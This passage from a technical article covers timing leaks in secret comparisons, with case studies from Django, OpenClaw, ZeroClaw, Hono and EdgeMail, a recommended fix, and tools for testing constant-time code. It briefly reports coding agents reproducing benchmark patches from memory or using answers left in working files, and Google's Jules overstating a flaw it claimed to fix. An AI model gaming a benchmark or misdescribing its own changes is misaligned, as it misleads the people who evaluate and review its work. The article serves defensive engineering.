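The corrected function records that the login must fail and continues. Before it rejects the login, it hashes a random string with the default password hasher. It does the same when it can't identify the method that produced the stored hash, another case in which the old code returned early. Manfre's fix therefore covers a second path that a patch aimed only at unusable passwords would have missed. The word "reduce" in the code's comment about the timing difference is accurate, because the dummy hash may not take exactly as long as a real check.

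Manfre's test replaces the hashing function with a stand-in and checks that the program calls it in all three cases: no password, an unusable password and an unidentifiable hash. Checking for calls instead of measuring time gives the same result on every run, but it could reject a secure solution that did equivalent work through another function. The five engineers who reviewed SusVibes looked for this kind of dependence on a particular implementation.

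Django released the fix in July 2024 and rated the vulnerability "low" under its security policy. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-39329* (2024), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it 5.3 out of 10, or medium. GitHub's *GHSA-x7q2-wr7g-xqmf* (2024) rates it "moderate" and classifies it as CWE-208. All three describe the same attack in similar words, so the difference probably comes from the rating schemes.

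These ratings are modest because the leak is easy to measure but reveals only that certain accounts exist. With a leaky token comparison, the token may give full access but is very hard to extract over a network. A severity rating has to account for both what a leak reveals and how hard it is to exploit, not just the size of the timing difference.

Django still had a leak of this kind after the 2024 fix. In February 2026, Django (2026) announced a fix for CVE-2025-13473, which let attackers find usernames by timing logins through mod_wsgi, a module that connects Python applications to the Apache web server. Django again rated the flaw "low". The flaw was in a separate function with its own password check, so correcting `verify_password()` could not guarantee this login path was safe.

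In the SusVibes case, the agent had to build a missing feature and wasn't told about any vulnerability, so the case doesn't show a model breaking a secure function while repairing it. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, wrongly describes SusVibes as asking agents to fix vulnerable code. The case does show that a capable agent can write a login check that works but still leaks, even with a general security reminder. A repair that rewrites such a function carries the same risk, but we can't tell from one example how often this happens.

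It isn't clear why the agent chose the early return. Refusing a login as soon as it can't succeed is a natural way to write the code. The model may also have remembered Django's old code, which had been public for years before the fix. Zhao and colleagues removed the projects' version histories so that agents couldn't look up the answer, but that doesn't remove what a model learned in training.

Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* ranks newer agents on the 200-task version of SusVibes. Compagna (2026) found in *Recall, not reasoning* that some agents tested for the ranking had reproduced the projects' official patches from memory and others had found answers left in their working files. The corrected scores for security remained far below those for function.

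Hyrax reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced working code in 59.8% of the tasks and working, secure code in 19.0%. The best combination in June 2026, the coding tool Cursor with GPT-5.5, reached 84.9% and 24.0%. So more than two thirds of the working solutions from each failed the security tests. These totals cover many types of weakness and don't show how many were timing leaks.

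## Correcting a secret comparison without opening another hole

Both people and models make mistakes when they replace an ordinary comparison of secrets. Some repairs leak the secret's length, some crash on unusual text, and one accepted any key of the wrong length. Suppose a Node.js service checks the API key in each request like this:

```js
function keyMatches(given, expected) {
  return given === expected;
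}
```

The `===` operator can stop at the first difference, which causes the timing leak. A repaired function must still accept the correct key, refuse keys of any other length, and handle any text a client sends without throwing an error. The original also has one fault unrelated to timing. It returns true when nobody has configured a key and the request doesn't contain one, because both values are `undefined`.

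### Constant-time comparison behind a length check

Node's `timingSafeEqual` takes two byte buffers and examines every byte, wherever the first difference is. It throws an error if the buffers have different lengths, so developers usually check the lengths first:

```js
const a = Buffer.from(given);
const b = Buffer.from(expected);
if (a.length !== b.length) return false;
return timingSafeEqual(a, b);
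```

The running time no longer reveals how much of a guess is correct, but it does reveal whether the guess has the right length, because a guess of any other length fails at once instead of going through the full comparison.

The maintainers of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, fixed this kind of comparison in several steps. GitLab's *OpenClaw has non-constant-time token comparison in hooks authentication* (2026) reports that the assistant originally used an ordinary string comparison for the tokens that outside programs send to its hooks. OpenClaw's *fix(security): harden hook and device token auth* replaced this with a shared function, `safeEqualSecret`, which checked the lengths first, as above.

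The same commit tried to slow down guessing by limiting each address to 20 failed attempts a minute, but the code compares the token before it applies the limit. After 20 failures, a wrong token gets a "too many requests" response instead of "unauthorized", but a correct one still gets in. An attacker who ignores the response can keep guessing, and keep timing the comparison, at full speed. One of the new tests checks that a correct token works while the limit is active.

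OpenClaw needed a second advisory, GHSA-jj6q-rrrf-h66h, in April 2026. The shared function already compared fixed-length values, but GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) reports that several other places in the code still had their own early length checks. Version 2026.4.2 switched them to the shared function. Corgea's *OpenClaw* describes the leak as low severity and notes that it did not by itself demonstrate an authentication bypass.

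Developers can also get the length check wrong. Before the first repair, OpenClaw's gateway compared the lengths of the two strings and then converted them to bytes. As o3co's *Constant-time string equality* explains, an emoji has length 2 in a JavaScript string but takes four bytes in UTF-8. A guess can therefore have the right string length but the wrong number of bytes, which makes `timingSafeEqual` throw an error. `safeEqualSecret` avoids this by converting first.

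Some documentation still recommends the early length check. eslint-plugin-node-security, which adds rules to a tool that scans JavaScript for mistakes, labels the check as correct on its *no-timing-unsafe-compare* page. The page's example of migrating old code omits the check, so every key of the wrong length would cause an error. The plugin's developers advertise error messages optimised for language models, so agents are among the intended readers.

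### When the length of a secret matters

Writers on secure comparison disagree about whether a length leak is a flaw. Paragon Initiative Enterprises' *Preventing Timing Attacks on String Comparison with a Double HMAC Strategy* calls it "a complete non-issue". Its argument concerns message authentication codes, whose length anyone can look up. Go's standard function reflects the same view. It returns immediately when the lengths differ, which a user complains about in *ConstantTimeCompare should not immediately return if the slices aren't of equal length*.

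For randomly generated tokens, the length is worth almost nothing even if the attacker doesn't know it. Suppose a token has L characters from an alphabet of q symbols. The number of possible tokens with at most L characters is

q + q² + … + q<sup>L</sup> ≈ q<sup>L</sup> × q/(q − 1).

Of all possible tokens with at most L characters from an alphabet of q characters, only about one in q is shorter than L. An attacker who tries short tokens first therefore wastes about 6% of the effort if the tokens are hexadecimal (q = 16), and less than 2% if they mix upper- and lowercase letters with digits. The length usually isn't secret anyway, because the program's source code or documentation gives the format.

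Leaking the length is a greater risk for passwords that people choose, because an attacker who knows it can discard every dictionary word of another length and see which accounts or servers have a short password worth attacking. OpenClaw's gateway accepts a password as an alternative to a token, so the leak could matter there. o3co sensibly uses the early length check for two values in a login protocol that restricts their lengths, and warns developers not to reuse the function where the length is sensitive.

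An early length check is acceptable for HMAC signatures and generated tokens with a known format. A reviewer should find out what kind of secret the code compares before calling the length check a vulnerability.

### A loop over the longer value

One way to avoid the early return is to keep comparing until the end of the longer value, treating missing bytes as zero:

```js
let diff = a.length ^ b.length;
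for (let i = 0; i < Math.max(a.length, b.length); i++) {
  diff |= (a[i] ?? 0) ^ (b[i] ?? 0);
}
return diff === 0;
```

The `^` operator gives zero only when two values are equal, and `|=` records any difference without leaving the loop.

ZeroClaw, an AI agent written in Rust, adopted this design on 15 February 2026, when fettpl's *fix: constant_time_eq no longer leaks secret length via early return* (2026) removed an early length check from otherwise constant-time code. The commit lists Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author.

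The new version still leaks the length. If the guess has g bytes and the secret has s, the loop runs max(g, s) times. The same diff shows that ZeroClaw's access tokens consisted of `zc_` followed by 32 hexadecimal digits, which makes 35 characters. For a secret of that length, the two versions behave as follows:

| Length of the guess | Loop passes with the early check | Loop passes with the longer-value loop |
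|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 35 |
| 34 | 0 | 35 |
| 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 36 | 0 | 36 |
| 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 350 | 0 | 350 |

The comparison takes the same time until the guess is longer than the secret, then takes longer with every extra byte. An attacker can find the secret's length by finding where the time starts to rise. Ben Nadel's *constant time equality check in coldfusion* describes this attack, in which the attacker starts with a very long string and shortens it until the timing looks constant.

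The change did make the length harder to measure exactly. With the early check, a guess of 35 bytes took 35 more passes than a guess of 36. In the new version, the two differ by one pass, so by the earlier formula, telling them apart takes about 35² = 1,225 times as many measurements. A rough estimate takes far fewer, because the attacker can send guesses thousands of bytes long. The attacker would also have to allow for the time the server takes to read a longer request, but that time rises steadily and doesn't hide the bend.

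In practice, the leak hardly matters for ZeroClaw because the token format is public and the one-time pairing code that the function checks always has six digits. The project didn't need the fix, and the commit's explanation could mislead someone who copies the function to protect a password.

Half an hour later, fettpl committed another change with the same model. It replaced `&&`, which skips the second test if the first fails, with `&`, which always runs both. It also replaced two visible branches inside the loop with calls that supply a zero when a byte is missing. Neither edit changed how many times the loop runs. As of June 2026, the project's documentation page, ZeroClaw Labs' *constant_time_eq*, still gives looping over the longer input as the way to avoid leaking length.

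The first commit also rewrote an unrelated test for odd-length strings, using a Rust function that was still unstable in the version the project used for its Docker image. fettpl had to restore the old line less than an hour and a half later. Changing only the comparison would have avoided this regression.

### Comparing the guess with itself

The running time can depend on the guess alone. If the lengths differ, the program can compare the guess with itself and return the opposite of the result:

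```js
return a.length === b.length
  ? timingSafeEqual(a, b)
  : !timingSafeEqual(a, a);
```

Here `a` holds the guess, so the comparison covers g bytes whether or not the lengths match. The running time has no bend at s, and the attacker learns only the length of their own input. Choosing between the two calls and reversing the result may still cause a slight timing difference, but it doesn't grow with the length of the secret.

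Cloudflare's *Using timingSafeEqual* has recommended this method since at least August 2026 and warns developers not to return early when the lengths differ. An older version of the page recommended returning early. Its Python example also read the sizes of two buffers before creating them, so every key of the right length, including the correct one, would have caused an error. Even examples from reputable companies need testing before a person or model copies them.

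The method depends on remembering that the lengths differed. EdgeMail, an email platform that runs on Cloudflare's servers, did not do this. ArgoBox's *When timingSafeEqual Isn't*, by EdgeMail's developer, includes a simplified version of the function. In outline, it worked like this:

```js
if (a.length !== b.length) b = a;
// compare every byte of a and b, collecting differences in diff
return diff === 0 && a.length === b.length;
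```

The last line should reject keys of different lengths. By then, however, `b` is a copy of `a`, so their lengths and bytes match, and any key of the wrong length passes. The developer doesn't say whether a model wrote the function, but a model asked to avoid an early return could easily make the same mistake.

ArgoBox overstates the bug by describing it as making every string equal to every other. The function still rejects a wrong key of the right length. It would therefore reject ArgoBox's own example of a match, `correct-api-key` and `anything-at-all`, because both strings have 15 characters.

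The early tests missed the bug for the same reason. They compared `abc` with `xyz`, and all the API keys in the test data had 32 characters. The developer found the bug only while writing a larger set of 143 tests, when a login with a shortened key succeeded. The repair stores the result of the length check before it changes `b`.

Raith (2016) had handled this correctly in a library with the same design. When that library replaces the second string with a copy of the first, it also sets `result` to 1, and nothing in the loop can reset `result` to zero. Recording the failure in the same block as the reassignment is safer than relying on a later check.

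### Hashing both values before comparing them

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns input of any length into 32 bytes, so hashing both values first removes the difference in length:

```js
return sha256(given) === sha256(expected);
```

Hono, a JavaScript web framework, compared hashes with the ordinary `===` in a function called `timingSafeEqual`. That operator can still stop at the first difference between the hashes. In February 2026 the maintainers issued an advisory, GHSA-gq3j-xvxp-8hrf, which rates the flaw's severity 3.7 out of 10. According to OSV's *Hono added timing comparison hardening in basicAuth and bearerAuth* (2026), they considered exploitation unlikely and described the change in version 4.11.10 as hardening.

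A separate record from July, OSV's *Hono* (2026), rates it 6.3 and states that attackers can infer valid credentials. The two ratings use different versions of the scoring system, but the descriptions also differ, and which description is more accurate depends on the secret.

As with the MD5 password check described earlier, an attacker can compute hashes offline until one starts with the digits they want. Finding a guess whose hash begins with j particular hexadecimal digits takes about 16<sup>j</sup> attempts. The attacker then sends 16 such guesses, one for each possible value of the next unknown digit, and looks for the slowest refusal.

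Suppose the secret is one of 10 million common passwords. After five digits, only about 10,000,000 / 16<sup>5</sup> ≈ 10 passwords still fit, and the attacker can try them all. Finding those five digits takes 5 × 16 = 80 guesses, plus a few million offline hashes for the fifth digit, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Each guess still needs as many timing measurements as a guess against a plain string comparison, so the attack remains very difficult over a network.

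Now suppose the secret is a random 128-bit token. The attacker could learn ten digits of the hash, or 40 bits, with about a trillion offline hashes for each guess at the last digit. This leaves 2<sup>88</sup> possible tokens, which the attacker can't list without hashing all 2<sup>128</sup>. Each further digit takes 16 times as much offline work. Hashing followed by `===` is therefore safe in practice for random tokens, but it leaks useful information about weak passwords. Hono's `bearerAuth` normally handles tokens and its `basicAuth` handles passwords, so the July description fits `basicAuth` better.

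A secret key prevents the attacker from computing the hashes offline. Paragon Initiative Enterprises describes two versions that use HMAC, a keyed hash. With a fixed key, an attacker can average out the noise by repeatedly measuring the same guess, but can't predict which guesses would match further unless the key is in published source code. With a new random key for every comparison, the position of the first difference is also random. Every wrong guess has the same chance, 16<sup>−j</sup>, of matching the first j digits, so an attacker learns nothing about the secret from repeated measurements. Paragon still recommends the language's own constant-time function where one exists.

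Some developers give coding agents the opposite advice. paralleldrive's *aidd-timing-safe-compare*, a rule file for agents, prohibits using `timingSafeEqual` or `hmac.compare_digest` on raw secrets. Agents must instead hash both values with SHA3-256, and may then compare the hashes with `===`. They must also report use of the standard functions as a medium-severity bug.

One of its reasons is sound: a compiler can optimise a hand-written constant-time loop in ways that bring the leak back, a concern Paragon shares. But the file's central claim that hashing makes guessing from timing impossible holds only for secrets an attacker can't list. SHA3-256 has no secret key, so the attack on common passwords works just as well against it. An agent that follows the rule could also replace a sound `hmac.compare_digest` call with the pattern Hono's maintainers removed. The rule allows a constant-time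 comparison of the hashes, which satisfies both sides.

Agents can also misjudge what an existing function does. In a May 2026 pull request to another project, Google's coding agent Jules labelled an issue involving Hono's function as critical and converted the two strings to byte arrays before passing them to the function (aloewright, 2026, *Sentinel*). One AI reviewer, CodeRabbit, had no comments, and another, Gemini Code Assist, called the conversion redundant.

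Besides being redundant, it would make the patch reject every valid key if the project used an older version of Hono. In those versions, the function compared the hashes and then also compared the original values with `===`, which tests whether two byte arrays are the same object in memory, not whether they contain the same bytes. The public discussion doesn't establish which version the project used, but a test with a correct key would show whether the patch accepts valid keys.

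### Non-ASCII text in Python

Python's `hmac.compare_digest` accepts values of different lengths, so it needs no length check. But according to its documentation, which OpenStack's *secretutils* reproduces, both values must be either bytes or text that contains only ASCII characters (basic English letters, digits and punctuation). With any other text the function raises an error, whereas `==` would have returned false.

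An outsider can easily trigger this, because Python web frameworks commonly decode header bytes into text that can include accented letters. The usual result is a server error instead of a refusal, which still keeps the attacker out but fills the logs and may set off alarms. The error becomes a vulnerability if the surrounding code catches it and continues as if the check had passed. If users can choose their own passwords, those with an accented letter in theirs can no longer log in.

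Python's developers anticipated the problem in 2012, while designing the function. In Python's *hmac.secure_compare() leaks information about length of strings*, one participant warned that code could work for a developer who tests with ASCII and then fail for users overseas. The advice was to convert the secret to bytes before comparing it. Sarj's *prefer constant time secret compare*, the documentation for a code-checking rule, recommends doing this with `.encode("ascii")`, but that raises an error for non-ASCII characters, which UTF-8 can represent.

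Agents have proposed this swap in real projects. In matdev83's *Sentinel*, another pull request from May 2026, Jules replaced `!=` and a set lookup with `secrets.compare_digest`, which is the same function under another name. According to the description, checking that each stored key is a string protects against errors. That check excludes missing keys and numbers, but a stored string can still contain non-ASCII text, and so can the key a client submits.

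The description also claims that the set lookup leaked how many characters matched. But Python first hashes the string with a random value that changes each time the program starts, and normally compares the strings themselves only if the full hashes match, so the lookup didn't have the leak that Jules described. The replacement compares the submitted key with every stored key in turn, and an automatic review by OpenAI's Codex flagged the extra work this creates for services with many keys. Such a service can keep a fast lookup by storing SHA-256 hashes of its randomly generated keys in a set and looking up the hash of the submitted key.

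Swapping in a constant-time comparison can also reverse or break the check, so the change needs a test with a correct secret. In March 2026, a contributor proposed replacing `!=` with `hmac.compare_digest` in AWX, a web interface for the automation tool Ansible. The pull request, benthomasson's *fix: use hmac.compare_digest() for timing-safe HMAC comparison* (2026), credits Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. When a maintainer asked whether existing tests covered the function, CodeRabbit answered that they did and listed three. Two check that AWX refuses a missing or wrong secret. The third should check that it accepts a valid one, but its developer had left the note "Ran out of coding time" and marked the test as expected to fail.

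A comparison that refused every connection would therefore have passed all three tests. The maintainer found the marker by reading the test and declined to approve the change. Nobody had shown that the new line worked, though there is no evidence in the discussion that it was wrong.

### Missing and empty secrets

Constant-time comparison functions correctly return true for two empty values. The surrounding code determines whether this lets an attacker in. Before its first repair, OpenClaw's hook code refused any request with an empty token. The repair removed that check, and `safeEqualSecret` rejects only missing values, so it would accept an empty token if the configured token were also empty. Other parts of the program may prevent that configuration, but OpenClaw's new tests cover only missing values, not empty ones.

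Cloudflare's current Python example has a similar gap. It checks only whether the configured secret is missing, so an empty secret would match an empty `Authorization` header. The JavaScript version stops with an error if the secret is missing or empty.

A fix to a secret comparison should also handle placeholder secrets. vuckro (2026) proposed a constant-time comparison for a PHP program that stored the word `prevent` as a placeholder until somebody generated real credentials. Anyone who reads the source code can find that word and submit it. The patch therefore explicitly rejects the placeholder and empty credentials, which matters more for security than the constant-time comparison.

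### A recommended version

Hashing both values and then comparing the hashes in constant time avoids all of these faults. Deno's *timing safe comparison*, documentation for another JavaScript runtime, recommends this combination. In Node.js, with checks for missing and empty values added, it looks like this:

```js
import { createHash, timingSafeEqual } from "node:crypto";

const digest = (text) =>
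  createHash("sha256").update(text, "utf8").digest();

function keyMatches(given, expected) {
  if (typeof given !== "string" || typeof expected !== "string") return false;
  if (expected === "") return false;
  return timingSafeEqual(digest(given), digest(expected));
}
```

The Python equivalent is:

```python
import hashlib
import hmac

def digest(text):
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode("utf-8", "surrogatepass")).digest()

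def key_matches(given, expected):
    if not isinstance(given, str) or not isinstance(expected, str):
        return False
    if expected == "":
        return False
    return hmac.compare_digest(digest(given), digest(expected))
```

Both hashes are 32 bytes long, so `timingSafeEqual` never throws a length error and the code needs no loop, reassignment or length check. The constant-time comparison also hides how many digits of the hashes match, which protects weak passwords as well as random tokens. The early returns depend only on the input's type and whether a key is configured, so they reveal nothing about the key's value. JSON input can contain half of a two-part Unicode character, which Python can't encode without the `surrogatepass` option.

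Paragon argues that hashing can't hide a length, because a long string takes longer to hash than a short one. That is true of the guess, whose length the attacker already knows. The secret adds a fixed amount of time to every request:

time = fixed work + hash(guess) + hash(secret).

The total time to hash the guess and the secret doesn't start rising when the guess reaches the length of the secret, as the time for a loop over the longer value does. SHA-256 works in blocks of 64 bytes, and every secret of up to 55 bytes fits in one block, so most keys take the same time to hash. A program can also hash the configured key once at startup, so that no comparison includes the time to hash it.

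The version above is meant only for secrets that the program holds in its configuration. HMAC signatures have a public, fixed length, so converting both to bytes and calling `hmac.compare_digest` directly is enough. A program that stores users' password hashes should call the verification function of its password-hashing library.

The program should also refuse to start without a real key, because `keyMatches` can't recognise a placeholder. The tests below check what the function returns. Each one corresponds to a mistake described above or to one that a small edit could introduce:

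| Input | Expected result | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The correct key | Accept | A check that refuses everything, or a reversed result |
| Same length, first character wrong | Refuse | A check that accepts everything |
| Same length, last character wrong | Refuse | A loop that ends too soon |
| The correct key without its last character | Refuse, no error | EdgeMail's lost length mismatch, or a length error |
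| The correct key with one character added | Refuse, no error | A comparison that covers only the shorter value |
| The correct key followed by a zero byte | Refuse | Padding with zeros but no length test |
| An empty value | Refuse | A missing check on the input |
| No value at all | Refuse, no error | A crash, or two missing values that count as equal |
| A number or list instead of text | Refuse, no error | A missing type check |
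| A wrong key with the right number of characters, one of them `é` | Refuse, no error | ASCII-only comparison, or string length confused with byte length |
| A correct key that contains `é`, if the program allows one | Accept | A repair that locks out existing users |
| No key configured, and the request sends nothing, an empty value or the placeholder | Refuse | A check that fails open |

The cases in the first and last rows should also run as complete requests to every endpoint that uses the function. In AWX, there was no evidence that a connection with a valid secret succeeded, and in OpenClaw, several call sites did not use the shared function.

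## Testing for timing leaks

Functional tests can't detect a timing leak, because an early-exit comparison and a constant-time one return the same answer for every pair of inputs. A test for timing leaks has to examine something other than the return value, such as the source code, the number of slow operations, the running time or the instructions the processor executes.

### Pattern rules in linters

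Linters are simple static analysers. A rule against timing leaks typically looks for an ordinary comparison in which one of the names suggests a secret, such as `token` or `signature`. It takes seconds, so it can run in the editor and again on every change. But it judges only names and calls, as these invented examples show:

| Code | Likely result | Is there a leak? |
|---|---|---|
| `token === expectedToken` | Warning | Yes |
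| `tokenType === "bearer"` | Warning, if the rule matches part of a name | No |
| `a === b`, where `b` holds an API key | No warning | Yes |
| A constant-time comparison that the program skips for some accounts | No warning | Yes |

A rule that trusts function names would also have accepted the faulty comparison functions from Hono and EdgeMail.

The rule is still useful because it finds the obvious cases with very little effort. After a model has fixed one comparison, running the rule over the whole project produces a list of others to check, but the list leaves out any timing leak that doesn't match the rule's pattern.

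### Counting expensive operations

A test can detect a skipped password hash by counting calls to the hash function instead of measuring time, as Manfre's test for the 2024 Django flaw does.

Django's developers had chosen this method years earlier, after Paglierani's public bug report, *Account enumeration through timing attack in password verification in django.contrib.auth*. At the time, Django refused a login almost instantly if the username didn't exist. Sasha Romijn measured the difference in response time on a local test site whose only user was `abbaf`. A script tried all 7,776 five-letter names made from the letters a to f, five times each. Attempts with the real username took 2 to 10 times as long as the others.

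Paglierani suggested an automatic test that would time many logins and compare the averages. Aymeric Augustin, one of Django's core developers, vetoed timing tests because people run Django's test suite on all kinds of machines, often while other programs are using the processor, and such tests "always fail randomly". He recommended checking that the hasher runs exactly once instead.

Here is a simple version of such a test, for an invented login function:

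```python
from unittest.mock import patch

def hashes_during_login(username):
    with patch("accounts.login.hash_password",
               wraps=hash_password) as spy:
        login(username, "wrong password")
    return spy.call_count

def test_every_refusal_hashes_once():
    for name in ["missing", "ordinary", "disabled", "no-password"]:
        assert hashes_during_login(name) == 1
```

The `wraps` option lets the test count calls while the program still runs the real function. The count doesn't depend on how fast or busy the machine is, so the test suits continuous integration, where a server builds and tests every change automatically. Requiring exactly one call also catches fixes that run the hasher more than once. Paglierani's first patch ran it twice on every login, which hid the leak but could add a few hundred milliseconds each time.

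A call count doesn't show how long each call takes. If old accounts use a faster hash setting than the dummy hash, both paths make one call but take different amounts of time. The count also doesn't show how the program compares the resulting hashes.

The larger weakness is that the test covers only the paths its author thought of. Django fixed the leak for missing accounts more than a decade ago, but accounts with unusable passwords leaked until 2024, and logins through mod_wsgi until 2026. A developer explains in Django's *Centralize mitigations against timing attacks targeting user enumeration* (2026) that the security team missed the mod_wsgi flaw because Django had no shared function for this check. Debian's *test_handlers.py*, a copy of one of Django's test files, now includes a counting test for mod_wsgi logins. Django contributors also plan to move the safeguard into one function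 that every login path calls, which would leave fewer places where developers could forget to add it.

### Measuring running time

A statistical test runs the compiled code many times with two kinds of input and checks whether the running times differ. *Dude, is my code constant time?* (Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede, 2016) introduced the best-known tool for this, dudect, in about 300 lines of C. Dudect needs no model of the processor because it times the code on the actual hardware.

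As Trail of Bits explains in its testing handbook, one class usually repeats a fixed input and the other contains random inputs. The tool picks a class at random for each run, so that a temporary slowdown affects both about equally. It then calculates Welch's t:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average times of the two classes, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. The numerator is the measured difference between the averages. The denominator estimates how much that difference would vary from noise alone, so t is the size of the difference relative to that variation.

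Suppose the averages are 1,000 and 1,003 nanoseconds and both standard deviations are 100 nanoseconds. With 10,000 runs per class, the denominator is √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41, and t is about 2.1 in size (the sign only shows which class was slower). With 100,000 runs, the denominator falls to √(0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.45, and t rises to 6.7. The leak is the same in both cases:

| Runs per class | Size of t |
|---|---|
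| 10,000 | 2.1 |
| 55,556 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 | 6.7 |
| 222,222 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 21.2 |

The dudect documentation describes a t value above 5 as very likely a leak and one above 10 as most likely a leak. With well-behaved noise, a single test of code without a leak would exceed 5 less than once in a million times. The tool's message changes only at 10. In one documented example, it still prints "maybe constant time" at t = 8.22, so an automated build should check the t value instead of the message.

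That example is an elliptic-curve function with a deliberate leak. Its t statistic was only 0.36 after about 10,000 measurements but had passed 10 after about 20,000. The leak in an ordinary `memcmp` comparison was much easier to catch, with t = 1,271 after 370,000 measurements. For a constant-time comparison, the printed t values stayed below 3 through more than 70 million measurements.

A pass therefore means little unless the report also gives the number of runs and the smallest leak they could have detected. The formula for the attacker's measurements, n = 2(zσ/Δ)², also gives the number of runs needed per class if the test's threshold replaces z. That number needs some margin because noise moves t by about 1 in either direction. At 55,556 runs per class, the test in the example would miss the leak about half the time. Aiming for an average t of 7 takes about 109,000 runs per class and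 catches the leak roughly 98% of the time. It is best to fix the number of runs in advance, since checking repeatedly and stopping at the first high t produces extra false alarms.

### Choosing inputs and reading the result

The two classes must also differ in the property that affects the timing. Suppose the secret is random, the fixed guess is 32 zero bytes and the other guesses are random. An early-exit comparison nearly always stops at the first byte in both classes, so the test passes despite the leak. To test a comparison against a secret, one class should match the secret completely, or at least in its first half, and the other should differ from it at the start. The documentation for dudect_bencher, a Rust version of dudect, warns that a tester must already have some idea what might cause the leak.

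A test can also pass because dudect can't detect two different paths through the code that happen to take the same time, according to CRoCS, a cryptography research group at Masaryk University. Those paths may take different times on another processor. A failed test doesn't show which line is responsible or prove that anyone could exploit the leak over a network.

Newer tools are designed to give results that are easier to use. With tacet, a library for Rust, the tester chooses an attacker, such as one on a neighbouring network, and the library estimates the probability of a leak. It reports a pass, an inconclusive result and an operation too fast to measure as separate outcomes. This is an improvement for automatic builds, where an inconclusive result from a noisy machine could otherwise count as a pass.

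Statisticians might also object to Welch's test because running times rarely follow a normal distribution. In the Django discussion, Paul McMillan rejected the related Student's t-test for this reason and recommended the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions. The objection is weaker for large samples, whose averages are almost normally distributed, but a few very slow runs can still inflate the standard deviation and hide a small leak. RTLF, a more recent tool, compares quantiles (such as the time under which a quarter of the runs finish) instead of averages.

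Unlike reading code, measuring its running time accounts for the hardware. Some processors take longer to multiply or divide certain numbers, so a program can leak a secret through timing even if none of its branches depend on that secret. Reparaz used dudect on a small ARM chip whose multiplier finishes early for some values, running the code on the chip and the statistics on an ordinary computer.

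### Tracking the secret through the program

Some tools don't measure time and instead check directly whether a secret affects a branch or a memory address.

Adam Langley built such a check, ctgrind, using Valgrind, a tool that runs a program and warns when a branch or a memory address depends on uninitialised memory. ctgrind marks the secret as uninitialised, so Valgrind follows it through every calculation and reports any line where it affects a branch or an address. TIMECOP packages the same method for testing cryptographic code.

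To test a secret comparison, the tester marks the stored key as secret and calls the function. The true-or-false result also depends on the key, and the caller has to branch on it, so the test must mark the result as public before returning. Otherwise, the test would flag every correct comparison.

The method checks only the code that runs, so a leak in an error path stays hidden until a test input reaches that path. Symbolic tools such as BINSEC/REL2 instead represent the secret as an unknown value and use a solver to check whether two different secrets could make the program take different branches or access different memory addresses. If so, the solver can produce an example pair.

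Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates*, compared these approaches on proposed digital signature schemes that should withstand quantum computers. They prepared 302 versions of 15 schemes, and treated the private key as the secret:

| Tool | Method | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| TIMECOP | Marks the key and follows one run | Alarms in every implementation; 67% of those checked by hand were false |
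| BINSEC/REL2 | Solves for secrets that behave differently | Every alarm checked by hand was real, but no analysis finished where it raised one |
| dudect | Welch's test on about 210,000 measurements | No alarms for LESS or Mirath, two schemes with confirmed flaws |
| RTLF | Quantiles of the same measurements | One alarm for LESS and two for Mirath |

Many of TIMECOP's false alarms arose because the private-key buffer also contained public data, so a developer who marks only the secret bytes should get fewer. Other false alarms came from branches that always go the same way in practice. BINSEC/REL2 reached its 30-minute limit or ran out of memory, and the researchers had let it vary only one byte of the key, so a scheme isn't proven safe just because the tool reported no leak.

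The confirmed flaws in LESS and Mirath were memory accesses at positions that depend on secret data. These accesses affect which data is in the processor's cache, a small fast memory, and an attacker on the same machine may be able to observe this. The effect on total running time can be too small for a test like dudect to find. RTLF's three alarms aren't good evidence that it did better than dudect, because Adjonyo and colleagues had set it to a false-alarm rate of 9% in tests of sound code.

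Adjonyo and colleagues reported 26 issues to the schemes' developers, who had fixed five by publication. The researchers recommend measurement as a "last line of defense" after the other tools.

### Comparing execution traces

Another way to detect secret-dependent behaviour is to run the program with different inputs and compare the runs. Microwalk records the branches and memory addresses of each run and calculates how much information they reveal about the input. DALC-CT, which Njungle and colleagues published in 2026, only counts the executed instructions in each of 13 classes, such as integer loads and slow arithmetic. It reports a violation if any count differs between two inputs.

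The DALC-CT paper tests an early-exit password comparison, compiled without optimisation, in which the password is "secret". The correct guess took 242 load instructions, while the guess "secure" took 153 because the loop stopped at the fourth letter. A constant-time version took 259 loads for both guesses. DALC-CT gave the expected verdict on all 22 well-known test cases and never needed more than five runs to expose a leak.

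The counts are exact, so noise doesn't affect them. But a function can have equal counts for different secrets and still not be constant-time. If one secret leads to an addition and another to a subtraction, both branches count as one instruction of the same class. A table lookup at a secret position executes the same load instruction for every position, so DALC-CT would miss the kind of flaw found in LESS and Mirath. Njungle and colleagues acknowledge that the tool ignores instruction order and cache effects.

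Whether this test finds a leak also depends on the inputs. The second example in the DALC-CT paper is a calculation that does an extra multiplication for each 1 in a secret binary number. The paper compares 10001100, which has three 1s, with 11110000, which has four. Two numbers with four 1s each would have produced equal counts, and the test would have missed the leak. DALC-CT therefore generates random inputs, but these could still miss a leak that depends on one rare value.

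Formal checkers analyze code mathematically and are designed to cover every input. In principle, they can prove that no branch or memory address depends on a secret. They require annotations and expert attention, and they often work poorly on large programs. A proof holds only for the checked version of the code.

### How compilers put leaks back

A compiler translates source code into the instructions that a processor runs. C and similar languages require it to preserve the program's results but not its running time, so it may substitute a faster way to compute the same answer.

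Consider a function that returns `x` if a secret bit is 1 and `y` if it is 0. A constant-time version avoids an `if` by using a mask:

```c
uint32_t mask = -(uint32_t)bit;  /* all ones, or all zeros */
return (x & mask) | (y & ~mask);
```

Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, traced what LLVM, the framework behind the Clang compiler, can do with code like this:

1. A simplification step recognises that the arithmetic always returns either `x` or `y`.
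2. It replaces the arithmetic with a general instruction to select one of two values.
3. A later step translates that instruction for the target processor. On x86-64 it may use a conditional move, which has no branch. On RISC-V or MIPS it may use a branch on the secret bit.

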